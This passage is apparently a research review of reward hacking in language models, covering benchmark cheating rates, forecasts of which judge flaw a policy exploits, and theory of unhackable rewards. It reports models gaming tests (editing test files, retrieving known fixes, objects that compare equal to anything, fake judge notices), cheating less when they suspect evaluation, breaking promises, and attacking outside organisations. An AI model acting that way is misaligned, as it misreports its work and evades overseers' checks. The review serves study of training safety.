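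In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (June 2026), Jain, who works at the coding company Cursor, measured a narrower kind of hacking, in which the model retrieves the known fix for a bug instead of working it out. An automated auditor reviewed 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and classified 63 percent of the successful ones as hacks of this kind. Jain then removed the project history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmarks again. The table shows the scores on the multilingual version of SWE-bench, at each model's highest tested effort.

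| Model | Standard access | Restricted access | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

Each new Claude model lost more points than the one before, while the two GPT models lost about the same. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, is weaker than Opus 4.8 but lost more on SWE-Bench Pro, at 20.7 points against 14.1. Cursor competes with the companies whose models it tested, but its own model looked worst, so the study is hard to dismiss as marketing.

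METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, though this finding has no percentage attached. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests.

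| Study | What counts as cheating | Pattern with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Thaman | Any of six logged exploits, even with a right answer | No clear link with success; higher after heavy reinforcement learning |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Unintended behaviour that scores well | Higher after reasoning training |
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing a test that contradicts the instructions | Generally higher, but lower in newer Claude models |
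| SpecBench | Passing visible tests and failing hidden ones | Lower in stronger models |
| Jain | Retrieving a known fix | Higher in newer Claude models, flat in GPT models |
| METR | Exploiting bugs or using forbidden strategies | Highest in GPT-5.6 Sol |

### The case that stronger models will cheat less

There are good reasons to expect cheating to fall. A stronger model can better infer what the user wants from an incomplete specification, which is how Zhao and colleagues explain the smaller gaps in SpecBench. It also has less need for shortcuts when it can do the task. Developers can also train models not to cheat, as the change from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to its successors suggests.

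Stronger models may also respond better to clear instructions. When Zhong and colleagues told GPT-5 to stop and explain if a test was wrong, its cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks fell from 92 to 1 percent. With the same instruction, o3 still cheated 33 percent of the time. On another set, letting the model flag a faulty task and quit cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

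Evidence from the newest models adds to this case. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a December finding that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The forum author peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks with planted shortcuts. Its average cheating rate was about 10 percent, compared with about 30 percent for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, and it hardly cheated at all on most of the tasks.

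But peralice then took a task on which Fable 5.2 did cheat and added one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line had only lowered the rate from 57 to 53 percent. If a model cheats less when it thinks it is being tested, then a low rate on a recognisable test understates how much it cheats elsewhere. The experiment used one sentence in one environment, and peralice calls the results tentative. On an ordinary benchmark task with a weak grader, though, Fable 5.2 also tuned its solution to the test cases and did work where the grader wouldn't measure it.

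METR had raised this worry in general terms a few months earlier. It was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since obvious cheating suggests that the developer would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to evade detection. Low rates are therefore hard to interpret on their own. But if low rates were always treated as a sign of evasion, every result would be bad news, so it is more useful to check whether a model still behaves well when it has no reason to suspect a test.

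A larger problem for the reward designer is that all of these are finished models, which their developers had already trained, in part, to behave well. Training on a flawed reward does the opposite, because it reinforces exploits that increase the reward, even ones the policy rarely produces at first. A low cheating rate in a finished model is therefore good for its users, but it doesn't show that the model could safely be trained on a flawed reward.

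### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Averaging the rates or counting how many studies point each way can mislead. The results for o3 show the problem with averaging.

| Set-up | Cheating rate for o3 |
|---|---|
| METR's software and research tasks, before release | 1–2% |
| Reward Hacking Benchmark, standard tasks | 11.8% |
| Reward Hacking Benchmark, hard tasks | 19.6% |
| Impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, strictest prompt | 33% |
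| Impossible SWE-bench tasks | 49% |
| Impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, loosest prompt | Over 85% |

The model is essentially the same in every row, but the task, the instructions and the definition of cheating differ, and together they change the rate by a factor of more than 40. An average of these figures would mostly reflect how many impossible tasks it included. The effect of the prompt's wording is also inconsistent. Rogero reprints a 2025 test by METR in which a model hacked in 80 percent of attempts under the original prompt and in 95 percent when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had likely intended.

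Which of two models cheats more can also depend on whether cheating is defined as attempting to exploit a flaw or succeeding. Suppose that cheating takes three steps: the model must notice a flaw, choose to exploit it and make the attempt work. A weak model notices 20 percent of flaws, tries to exploit 60 percent of those and succeeds in 25 percent of its attempts. A stronger model trained against cheating notices 80 percent, tries to exploit 10 percent of those and succeeds in 75 percent of its attempts. The weak model tries to exploit more of the flaws (12 percent against 8), but the stronger model successfully exploits more of them (6 percent against 3).

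| | Attempts | Successful exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 12% | 3% |
| Strong model | 8% | 6% |

The strong model is six times less willing to cheat. It cheats less if we count attempts, but twice as much if we count successes. Real studies also differ in which they count. Thaman's record includes attempts that earned nothing, such as crashing the grader, while the impossible tasks register only cheating that works. Counting successes is closer to what matters for training, because a reward reinforces only what works, although counting attempts reveals more about the model's inclinations.

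Cheating also affects the measurement of capability. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. On a graph of cheating against capability, the model's position on the capability axis would therefore depend on how its cheating was treated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from METR, that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

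Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, faced the same problem on a larger scale when they reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety. They did not calculate a combined effect, and they avoided comparing numbers across papers when differences in method meant the numbers measured different things. When studies disagreed, they looked for differences in method that could explain why, rather than counting how many studies supported each side.

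Comparisons within one study, such as DeepSeek-V3 against R1-Zero, work fairly well here because they hold the tasks and definitions fixed. In these comparisons, reinforcement learning for reasoning tends to raise cheating. Results for capability in general are mixed, and much of the difference comes from whether a study counts retrieved answers, broken instructions or incomplete work as cheating. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that stronger models cheat more often.

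### More elaborate exploits and greater damage

The case that more capable policies use more sophisticated exploits is stronger, partly because the claim is almost true by definition. A policy can't carry out an exploit that is beyond its abilities. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 forum post, argues that many recent exploits would have been too difficult for any model from before 2024. In one, METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a script that trains a model further. After several failed attempts, o1-preview rewrote the script to copy the original model and add random noise to it, so that it looked as if training had taken place.

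The post predicts that difficult exploits will become more common once models are capable enough to carry them out, but it doesn't predict how their frequency will change after that. This pattern resembles the sudden shifts in Pan and colleagues' simulations, but the post's evidence is a collection of cases. Nobody has measured the complexity of exploits on a common scale, and people may simply be looking harder at newer models.

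The variety of a policy's exploits matters to a defender, as well as their complexity. On one set of impossible tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests, which accounted for more than 79 percent of their cheating. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each accounting for at least 14 percent of their cheating. One was to return an object that compares as equal to anything, so that every comparison in the test succeeds. Making the test files read-only stopped most of the cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, but it could not stop methods that don't edit those files.

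Evidence on damage is thinner. In SpecBench, the worst gap between scores on visible and hidden tests was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Larger programs have more places where features must work together, and visible tests cover only a few of them. However, program size explained only about a fifth of the variation in gaps. If people give stronger models larger jobs, the worst failures could get worse even while the average gap between stronger and weaker models narrows. The most serious known case is from July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face and several other organisations, apparently to cheat on tests.

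### Cheating when a task is hard

Thaman tested the effect of difficulty directly by making harder versions of the same jobs, with more data, tighter limits and more checks, but the same available exploits. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
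| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be reliable on their own, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Failing a test also seems to make models cheat more. When Zhong and colleagues let models resubmit after a failed test, the average cheating rate on impossible SWE-bench tasks rose from 33 to 38 percent.

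Difficulty makes cheating more likely, but policies also cheat on tasks they could have solved honestly. One of Thaman's standard tasks took about eight tool calls to solve honestly by working through a server log. In one run, o3 found a file with the answers and copied them in two calls. When Thaman removed access to the file, o3 solved the task honestly.

Jain's figures suggest that this is common. Opus 4.8 solved 87.1 percent of SWE-Bench Pro with standard access, and if 63 percent of those solutions were retrieved fixes, retrieval accounted for about 55 percent of all tasks. Yet restricting access lowered its score by only 14.1 points. If the whole loss came from those tasks, the model could solve roughly three-quarters of them without looking up the fix. It seems to have looked up most of these fixes because doing so took less effort, even though it could have solved the tasks itself.

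Greater capability therefore affects the exploitation of a flawed reward in two opposing ways. On a fixed set of tasks, a stronger policy can solve more of them honestly. But developers don't keep the tasks fixed. They have reason to replace questions the policy always solves with harder ones, and the advantage formula favours exploits most on hard questions.

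## Which flaw will a policy exploit first, and does one exploit lead to others?

A judge usually has several flaws, and its designer may have time to fix only the most dangerous one before training starts. In November 2026, Lyu and colleagues predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first by measuring both how often each flawed pattern fooled the judge (its false-positive rate) and how often the policy produced that pattern before training. This was far more reliable than using the false-positive rate alone, which was wrong half the time.

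### Exposure

Training can reinforce a pattern only when the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, so a string that the judge always accepts does no harm if the policy never writes it. A pattern's *exposure* is the fraction of answers that contain it multiplied by the fraction of those that the judge accepts. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers per training step gives the expected number of rewarded answers with that pattern at each step.

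Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step and the judge has two flaws.

| Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Share of those the judge accepts | Rewarded answers per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 20% | 1.5 |
| B | 1% | 90% | 2.3 |

Pattern B should win, although the policy produces it only a third as often as A. Each rewarded answer makes a pattern slightly more common, which leads to more rewarded answers, so an early lead tends to grow. The outcome depends on how often the policy produces each pattern as well as on the acceptance rate. If the policy produced B in only 0.5 percent of its answers, B would earn 1.2 rewarded answers per step and A would be ahead.

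### Testing the forecast

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. They studied 14 patterns, mostly the trivial strings described earlier, such as "{" and "Thought process:".

Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 sampled answers matched any of the 14 patterns, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with strings that matched the patterns. They trained three versions of the policy, and each pattern made up 0.3 percent of the examples for one version, 1.2 percent for another and 4.0 percent for the third. This let them vary how often the policy produced a pattern without changing the judge.

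Before each run, they tried each string on the judge with 471 problems and sampled 4,000 answers from the policy. This audit takes fairly little compute, since 4,000 is about 5 percent of the number of answers in one training run. They then trained for 300 steps. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of all test answers that were wrong, used the pattern and fooled the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks.

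A policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, which covered seven judges and included three control runs without planted strings.

| Basis for the forecast | First exploit named correctly |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 |
| Frequency in the policy's answers alone | 2 of 12 |

In five of the 12 runs, the winning pattern ranked first on neither rate, only on their product.

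These 12 runs are not fully independent, because they started from only three versions of the policy. Six further runs, each with its own starting policy, provide a cleaner test. In each, the researchers planted two patterns, which together appeared in 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. They chose pairs in which one pattern was more frequent and the other fooled the judge more often. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs. The table shows one run for each of two pairs.

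| Pattern | Produced | Accepted | Rewarded answers per step | Exploited from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Step 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | Step 50 |
| An empty claim that the answer is provably correct | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Step 60 |
| A fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | Never |

In the first pair, the more frequent pattern won. In the second, the pattern that the judge accepted more often won.

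Exposure also roughly predicts when a pattern will take hold. In the main runs, a pattern typically took hold after it had earned a few hundred rewards (234 to 804), so doubling its exposure roughly halved the wait. The researchers' fitted formula predicts that pattern B in the invented example would take hold at around step 120. The margin of error is wide, from about half the predicted step to almost double, and in all six later runs the pattern took hold earlier than the formula's central estimate.

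This timing rule may not apply to other policies. In the experiments by Deng and colleagues, the number of exploits counted before training was a poor predictor of the onset of hacking, even though that count was close to a measure of exposure, because every successful exploit earned the full reward. Exposure therefore seems more useful for ranking the flaws one policy might exploit than for comparing policies.

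Lyu and colleagues also tested the effect of patching one flaw. In four repeated runs, they used a rule to reject one pattern automatically. In two of these runs, they blocked the string that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited before, and a different exploit appeared only 10 or 20 steps later than the original one had. A patch may delay exploitation only briefly if another flaw has nearly the same exposure.

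### Why exploits took hold only on hard problems

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, all on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It occurred in none of the 12 runs on easy problems, which the model had solved five to seven times in eight. Exposure to rewarded examples can't explain this difference, because some patterns on easy problems had an expected 9.4 rewarded answers per step and were still never exploited.

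The advantage formula can. The researchers' training code calculates the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the group size, so the figures are slightly lower than those from the version used earlier. If the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of:

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

If an exploit is the only accepted answer in its group, q is 1/8 and the advantage is √6.125, or about 2.5. If the judge also accepts five honest answers, q is 6/8 and the advantage is √0.292, or about 0.5. The exploit's reward is 1 in both cases, but it is reinforced more than four times as strongly when the honest attempts fail.

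In the actual runs the gap was smaller, because groups varied. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted 19 to 23 percent of answers on hard problems and 61 to 67 percent on easy ones, so a rewarded exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems. Skipping the division by the standard deviation, as some training methods do, would not remove the difference. The advantage would then be 1 − q, which is about 0.8 on hard problems and between 0.3 and 0.4 on easy ones.

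When the judge rejects an exploit, training makes the policy less likely to use it again. On average, an exploit becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other answers. Suppose the judge accepts a particular string 60 percent of the time. On hard problems, where the judge accepts about 21 percent of answers, the string's average advantage is (0.60 − 0.21) / √(0.21 × 0.79), or +0.96. On easy problems, where the judge accepts about 65 percent, the same calculation gives −0.10, and training slowly removes the string.

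By this reasoning, pattern A in the invented example would probably fade on hard problems even without a rival, since its 20 percent acceptance rate is no better than average. The one wrong forecast among the four patched runs has a similar explanation. The forecast, based on exposure, was the fake system notice, but that exploit never became common. The judge accepted it only 30 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the policy's answers overall.

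Lyu and colleagues therefore built a second score, which multiplies a pattern's frequency by its average advantage. Both this score and exposure ranked the same pattern first in each of the 12 exploited main runs and the six two-pattern runs, but the new score was better at identifying patterns that would never be exploited. In the 24 runs that compared hard and easy problems, it ranked a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 97.4 percent for exposure and 93.7 percent for the false-positive rate. The false-positive rate is therefore a good guide to which flaws could be exploited at all, but a poor guide to which will be exploited first.

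The hard and easy problems also came from two collections in different proportions, so they differed in more than difficulty. The gap in advantage remained when the researchers looked only at problems from one collection, but they didn't train on those problems alone.

### Where the forecast stops

The evidence comes from one small policy, problems with whole-number answers and a list of 14 known patterns. A larger policy might find exploits that nobody has listed. The planting is also artificial. In the main runs, the planted strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and the control runs without them showed no exploitation.

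Hacking examples can get into real training data, though, for instance when developers train one model on another's outputs. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), which Lyu and colleagues cite, found that hacking reappeared during reinforcement learning when only about 1 percent of the training data consisted of such examples. The two-pattern runs, at 3 to 3.8 percent, were not far above that level.

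Exposure also doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. In six of the main and follow-up runs, a second pattern later took hold, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. For example, the judge initially accepted about a fifth of all answers, so "{" and "Thought process:" were both well above average, and "{" spread faster because it was more frequent. Once "{" filled most of each group, average acceptance rose towards 69 percent. "Thought process:", which was accepted 86 percent of the time, could still gain, and it had replaced "{" by the end of the run.

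A second exploit can replace the first only if the policy still produces the second. In one run, the judge accepted the second exploit more often, but the policy had already stopped producing it, so the first remained. To predict which exploit a run will end with, a designer therefore needs to track, throughout training, how often the policy produces each exploit and how often the judge accepts it.

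### Exploits that the policy has not been trained on

Exposure assumes that rewarding one pattern doesn't change how often the policy produces the others. That may be reasonable for meaningless strings, but exploits in programming tasks have more in common, so a policy that learns to edit a test file might also become more likely to fake a missing component or read a file of answers.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tested this with about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own flawed grader, and a secure grader checked whether the code worked. The easiest exploit was to insert a particular string as a comment. In a harder one, the submitted code could alter the inputs the grader used to compute the right answers.

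The researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, then tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent, and Qwen fewer than 5 percent.

Both models had therefore become able to find new kinds of exploit, but only GPT-OSS often did so without being asked. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when prompted. The tendency to use exploits seems to have spread much more than the ability to find them.

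These models learned from written examples, and results from reinforcement learning may differ. EleutherAI tried to produce hacking in smaller Qwen 3 models by reinforcement learning alone, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all. In one run, the gap between the flawed graders' rewards and the secure grader's grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of that gap came from honest but buggy code that the flawed graders accepted. One exploit therefore does not automatically lead to others, and two model families can differ greatly.

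IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* (2026) describes experiments that used reinforcement learning on four tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one, a model answered questions and reported whether its answers were right. When audits were rare, it learned to claim success every time. In another, a model could change the field that held its score. Models that had learned one exploit generally did better at other exploits or found them faster. A second model also cheated more after being fine-tuned on the outputs of one that cheated. The article gives no rates, so it supports the direction of these effects but not their size.

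### Policies that follow the grader

One exploit may lead to others because the policy learns something more general than a set of tricks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward hacking doesn't require this, since a model could learn to mark difficult tests as skipped purely out of habit, without representing a grader.

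Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader and one that follows its developer behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Stating a conflict in the prompt doesn't work well either. In one study, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

The researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of it, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks. If each copy uses the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'.

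The documents need to describe both sides. In early trials where they described only one, models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing, so a model that wrote double quotation marks might have been trying to please its users.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of a model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right target, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The researchers think this version had not learned its role well, since the original model already favoured the grader.

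They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests, and results were mixed in the other two. Conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed much less. A general improvement in absorbing the documents would probably have affected both kinds of conflict.

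A further test measured whether honesty also depended on the grader. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
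| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint kept its promise more reliably than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test could have made the late checkpoint look safer. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same widening gap.

Other evidence suggests that models track their graders without writing about them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's internal representations of more and less hackable environments differ, and that the difference grows during training. The model's training reward fell when Anthropic suppressed its internal representation of the grader.

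Learning to hack may also increase reward-seeking. The researchers took two models that others had trained to hack and measured how far each shifted one feature of its coding style towards the grader's preference. Hacking training increased the average shift from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce measurable reward-seeking, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the original finding.

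### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Working out what the grader rewards can earn a policy rewards on almost any task, unlike a trick that works on only one kind. A small extension of the exposure calculation shows why this difference could matter.

Suppose a run includes 100,000 answers, spread evenly over several kinds of task. Each kind has its own trick, which appears in 2 percent of its answers. Reasoning about the grader appears in only 0.2 percent of answers, but at that same rate in every kind of task. Assume both always earn a reward.

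| Kinds of task | Rewards for each local trick | Rewards for reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 200 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 |
| 50 | 40 | 200 |

If training covers more kinds of task but the total number of answers stays the same, each local trick gets less practice, while the general strategy of reasoning about the grader gets as much as before. If that reasoning started out ten times rarer, it would need 100 kinds of task to match the local tricks, instead of ten. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a more detailed toy model, reports a similar trade-off, in which a tendency to reason about reward can start out rarer and still dominate if training is varied enough.

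*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

The argument depends on rewards in one kind of task strengthening the same reasoning in others. A commenter on *Physics of RL* makes this point and adds that reward-seeking would have to transfer well enough to outweigh the ease of learning local skills. Many useful abilities, such as arithmetic and working out what the developer intended, are also just as general, so a variety of tasks doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking over honest work. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where graders have flaws, because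 it then earns rewards that following the developer's intention would miss.

### Wider misbehaviour and inoculation prompting

Learning to exploit rewards may also change how a policy behaves when there is no reward to exploit. Højmark and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (November 2025) in which training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those used in training. This may be because every rewarded exploit teaches the policy to pursue the grader's approval at the expense of what the developer wanted.

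*Inoculation prompting* is meant to break this link by changing the instructions used in training. In the programming question from the first section, one submission edits the test file. Rewarding that submission normally reinforces behaviour that goes against the request. If the developer adds a line to the training prompt saying that any way of making the tests pass is acceptable, editing the file follows the instructions. Rewarding the edit should then be less likely to teach the policy to disregard what people want. After training, the developer removes the line and hopes that the policy stops editing tests.

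The method leaves the flawed reward in place, so the policy may still learn to edit test files instead of learning to program. Højmark and colleagues call it a partial remedy and cite a 2026 paper by Dubiński and colleagues on unwanted behaviour that can spread despite it. The exploit might also return whenever a user's request resembles the training prompt.

EleutherAI's experiments suggest that inoculation prompts could also make a policy more likely to exploit every flaw during training. Its Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack in reinforcement learning unless the prompt explicitly told them to look for exploits. An inoculation prompt that merely permits exploits is milder, but it could have a similar effect. Accepting more exploitation during training to limit the damage elsewhere could be a good trade if the policy would find the exploit anyway, but a bad one otherwise.

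### What spread does to the forecast

An exposure audit can seem reassuring about patterns it doesn't find. If a pattern is missing from all 4,000 sampled answers, the policy probably produces it less than 0.075 percent of the time. Even if the judge always accepted it, the pattern would then appear in at most 0.19 rewarded answers per step, about a tenth of the lowest level at which any pattern took hold in Lyu and colleagues' main runs.

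That estimate holds only while nothing else makes the pattern more common. EleutherAI measured a 25 percent rate for unfamiliar exploits in GPT-OSS. At that rate, a step of 256 answers would contain 64 successful exploits, more than 300 times the audit's upper limit. The models, tasks and training differ too much for this to be a prediction, but it shows how wrong a starting estimate could be if exploits spread.

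A reward-seeking policy's next exploit is harder to predict because it depends on what the policy learns about the grader. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model found a grading script in its workspace and added unrelated code to its answer because the script checked for it. Sampling the starting policy would probably never have produced that code, and a different script would have led to a different exploit. The audit would therefore need to count searching for the grader as a separate pattern. Some o3 checkpoints looked for or read the grader in up to a third of samples on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, so this behaviour can be common enough to measure even when the resulting exploit is not.

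## Can a reward be written that no policy can exploit?

The Qwen Team concluded from experience with coding agents that no fixed reward stays effective as policies improve. The mathematics supports a narrower version of this claim. If a policy can mix its actions at random in any proportions, the only rewards it can never exploit are constant rewards, which give it nothing to learn from, and rewards that rank all policies exactly as the true objective does. Weaker guarantees exist, but they require restricting what the policy can do.

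### Unhackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true objective. Writing J for a policy's average total reward, the proxy is hackable if two policies π and π′ exist such that:

J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

If there is no such pair, the proxy is *unhackable*. An unhackable proxy can still give two policies the same score when one is better.

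Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and bedroom but none for the kitchen is unhackable, because a clean kitchen can make up for one neglected room but can't outweigh it. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2).

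This robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A language model's outputs are partly random, which makes unhackable proxies far rarer. Suppose there are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | True value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

If the policy must always produce the same outcome, the proxy is unhackable. The proxy correctly scores A above B and C, and it scores B and C equally. But the proxy can be hacked if the policy can mix outcomes. A policy that always produces B has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 0.9, while one that produces A 10 percent of the time and C the rest has a proxy value and a true value of 0.1.

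A better proxy can still be exploited. If B earned 0.8, a mixture of 85 percent A and 15 percent C would earn more, 0.85, although its true value is also 0.85 and B's is 0.9. If the proxy gives A 1 and C 0, it is safe only if it gives B exactly 0.9.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a general proof along the following lines. At any policy that gives every action some probability, each reward has a direction of change that raises it fastest. If the proxy and the true objective have different directions, some small change raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. If their directions are the same everywhere, they rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only policies close to the best, or only those nearly free of randomness, doesn't prevent exploitation, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction.

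A finite list of policies is different because it can leave out the troublesome mixtures. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for a finite list, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true objective. Such a proxy can be found by gradually changing the true reward until two policies tie, just before they would swap places in the ranking. In the example, this means lowering B's reward from 0.9 to 0.

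*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes a small correction to their theorem. The original fails if the policies' *visit counts* (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) all lie on a single line. For instance, when there are only two policies, a proxy is equivalent to the true reward if it ranks them correctly, hackable if it reverses them, and constant if it ties them. The corrected theorem excludes such cases.

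Even then, the theorem doesn't help a designer much, because it shows that a suitable proxy exists, but finding it requires knowing how the true objective ranks the policies. Skalse and colleagues also point out that a reward for a narrow task is almost always hackable if the true objective includes everything people care about.

A hackable proxy may still do no harm. A policy that fully optimises the proxy in the table always produces A, which is the best outcome, and there is no particular reason to expect training to stop at the misranked mixture. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and that their definition may be too strict.

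The definition also treats small and large errors alike. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a graded version that counts a disagreement between the proxy and the true reward only if each scores its higher-ranked policy above the other by more than a chosen margin. In the example, a disagreement counts for margins below 0.45 when B earns nothing, but only for margins below 0.05 when B earns 0.8, so the second proxy is hackable but much less dangerous.

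That paper developed the graded version for *world models*, which are learned simulations of how an environment responds. A policy trained in a simulation can exploit the simulation's errors even if the reward is perfect. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the simulation's probabilities are wrong by at most 0.1 percentage points. For a policy that plans about 10 steps ahead, the paper's simplest formula rules out disagreements larger than 0.1, which is 1 percent of the highest possible total reward. At 100 steps, it rules out only disagreements larger than 10 percent of the highest possible total.

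### Effort moves to what the grader measures

A policy can also do poorly on the true objective without finding any exploit, by neglecting whatever the grader doesn't measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) studies this using Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 model of employees who shift their effort towards tasks that their employer can measure.

Suppose an answer has two equally valuable qualities, coverage and accuracy, and the grader measures only coverage. Effort e produces √e of either quality, so doubling either one takes four times the effort, and the best split of effort between them is 50–50.

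In the model, the policy acts partly on the evaluation and partly on the true objective. The weight on the evaluation is λ, between 0 and 1. If a quality is truly worth w and the reward values it at r, it counts as follows in the policy's decisions:

- measured quality: λr + (1 − λ)w
- unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)w

With w and r both 1 and λ = 0.5, coverage counts for 1 and accuracy for 0.5. If e is the share of effort that goes to coverage, the policy maximises:

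√e + 0.5√(1 − e)

At the policy's best split, shifting a little effort between coverage and accuracy gains nothing. This happens when 1/√e = 0.5/√(1 − e), so coverage gets four times as much effort as accuracy.

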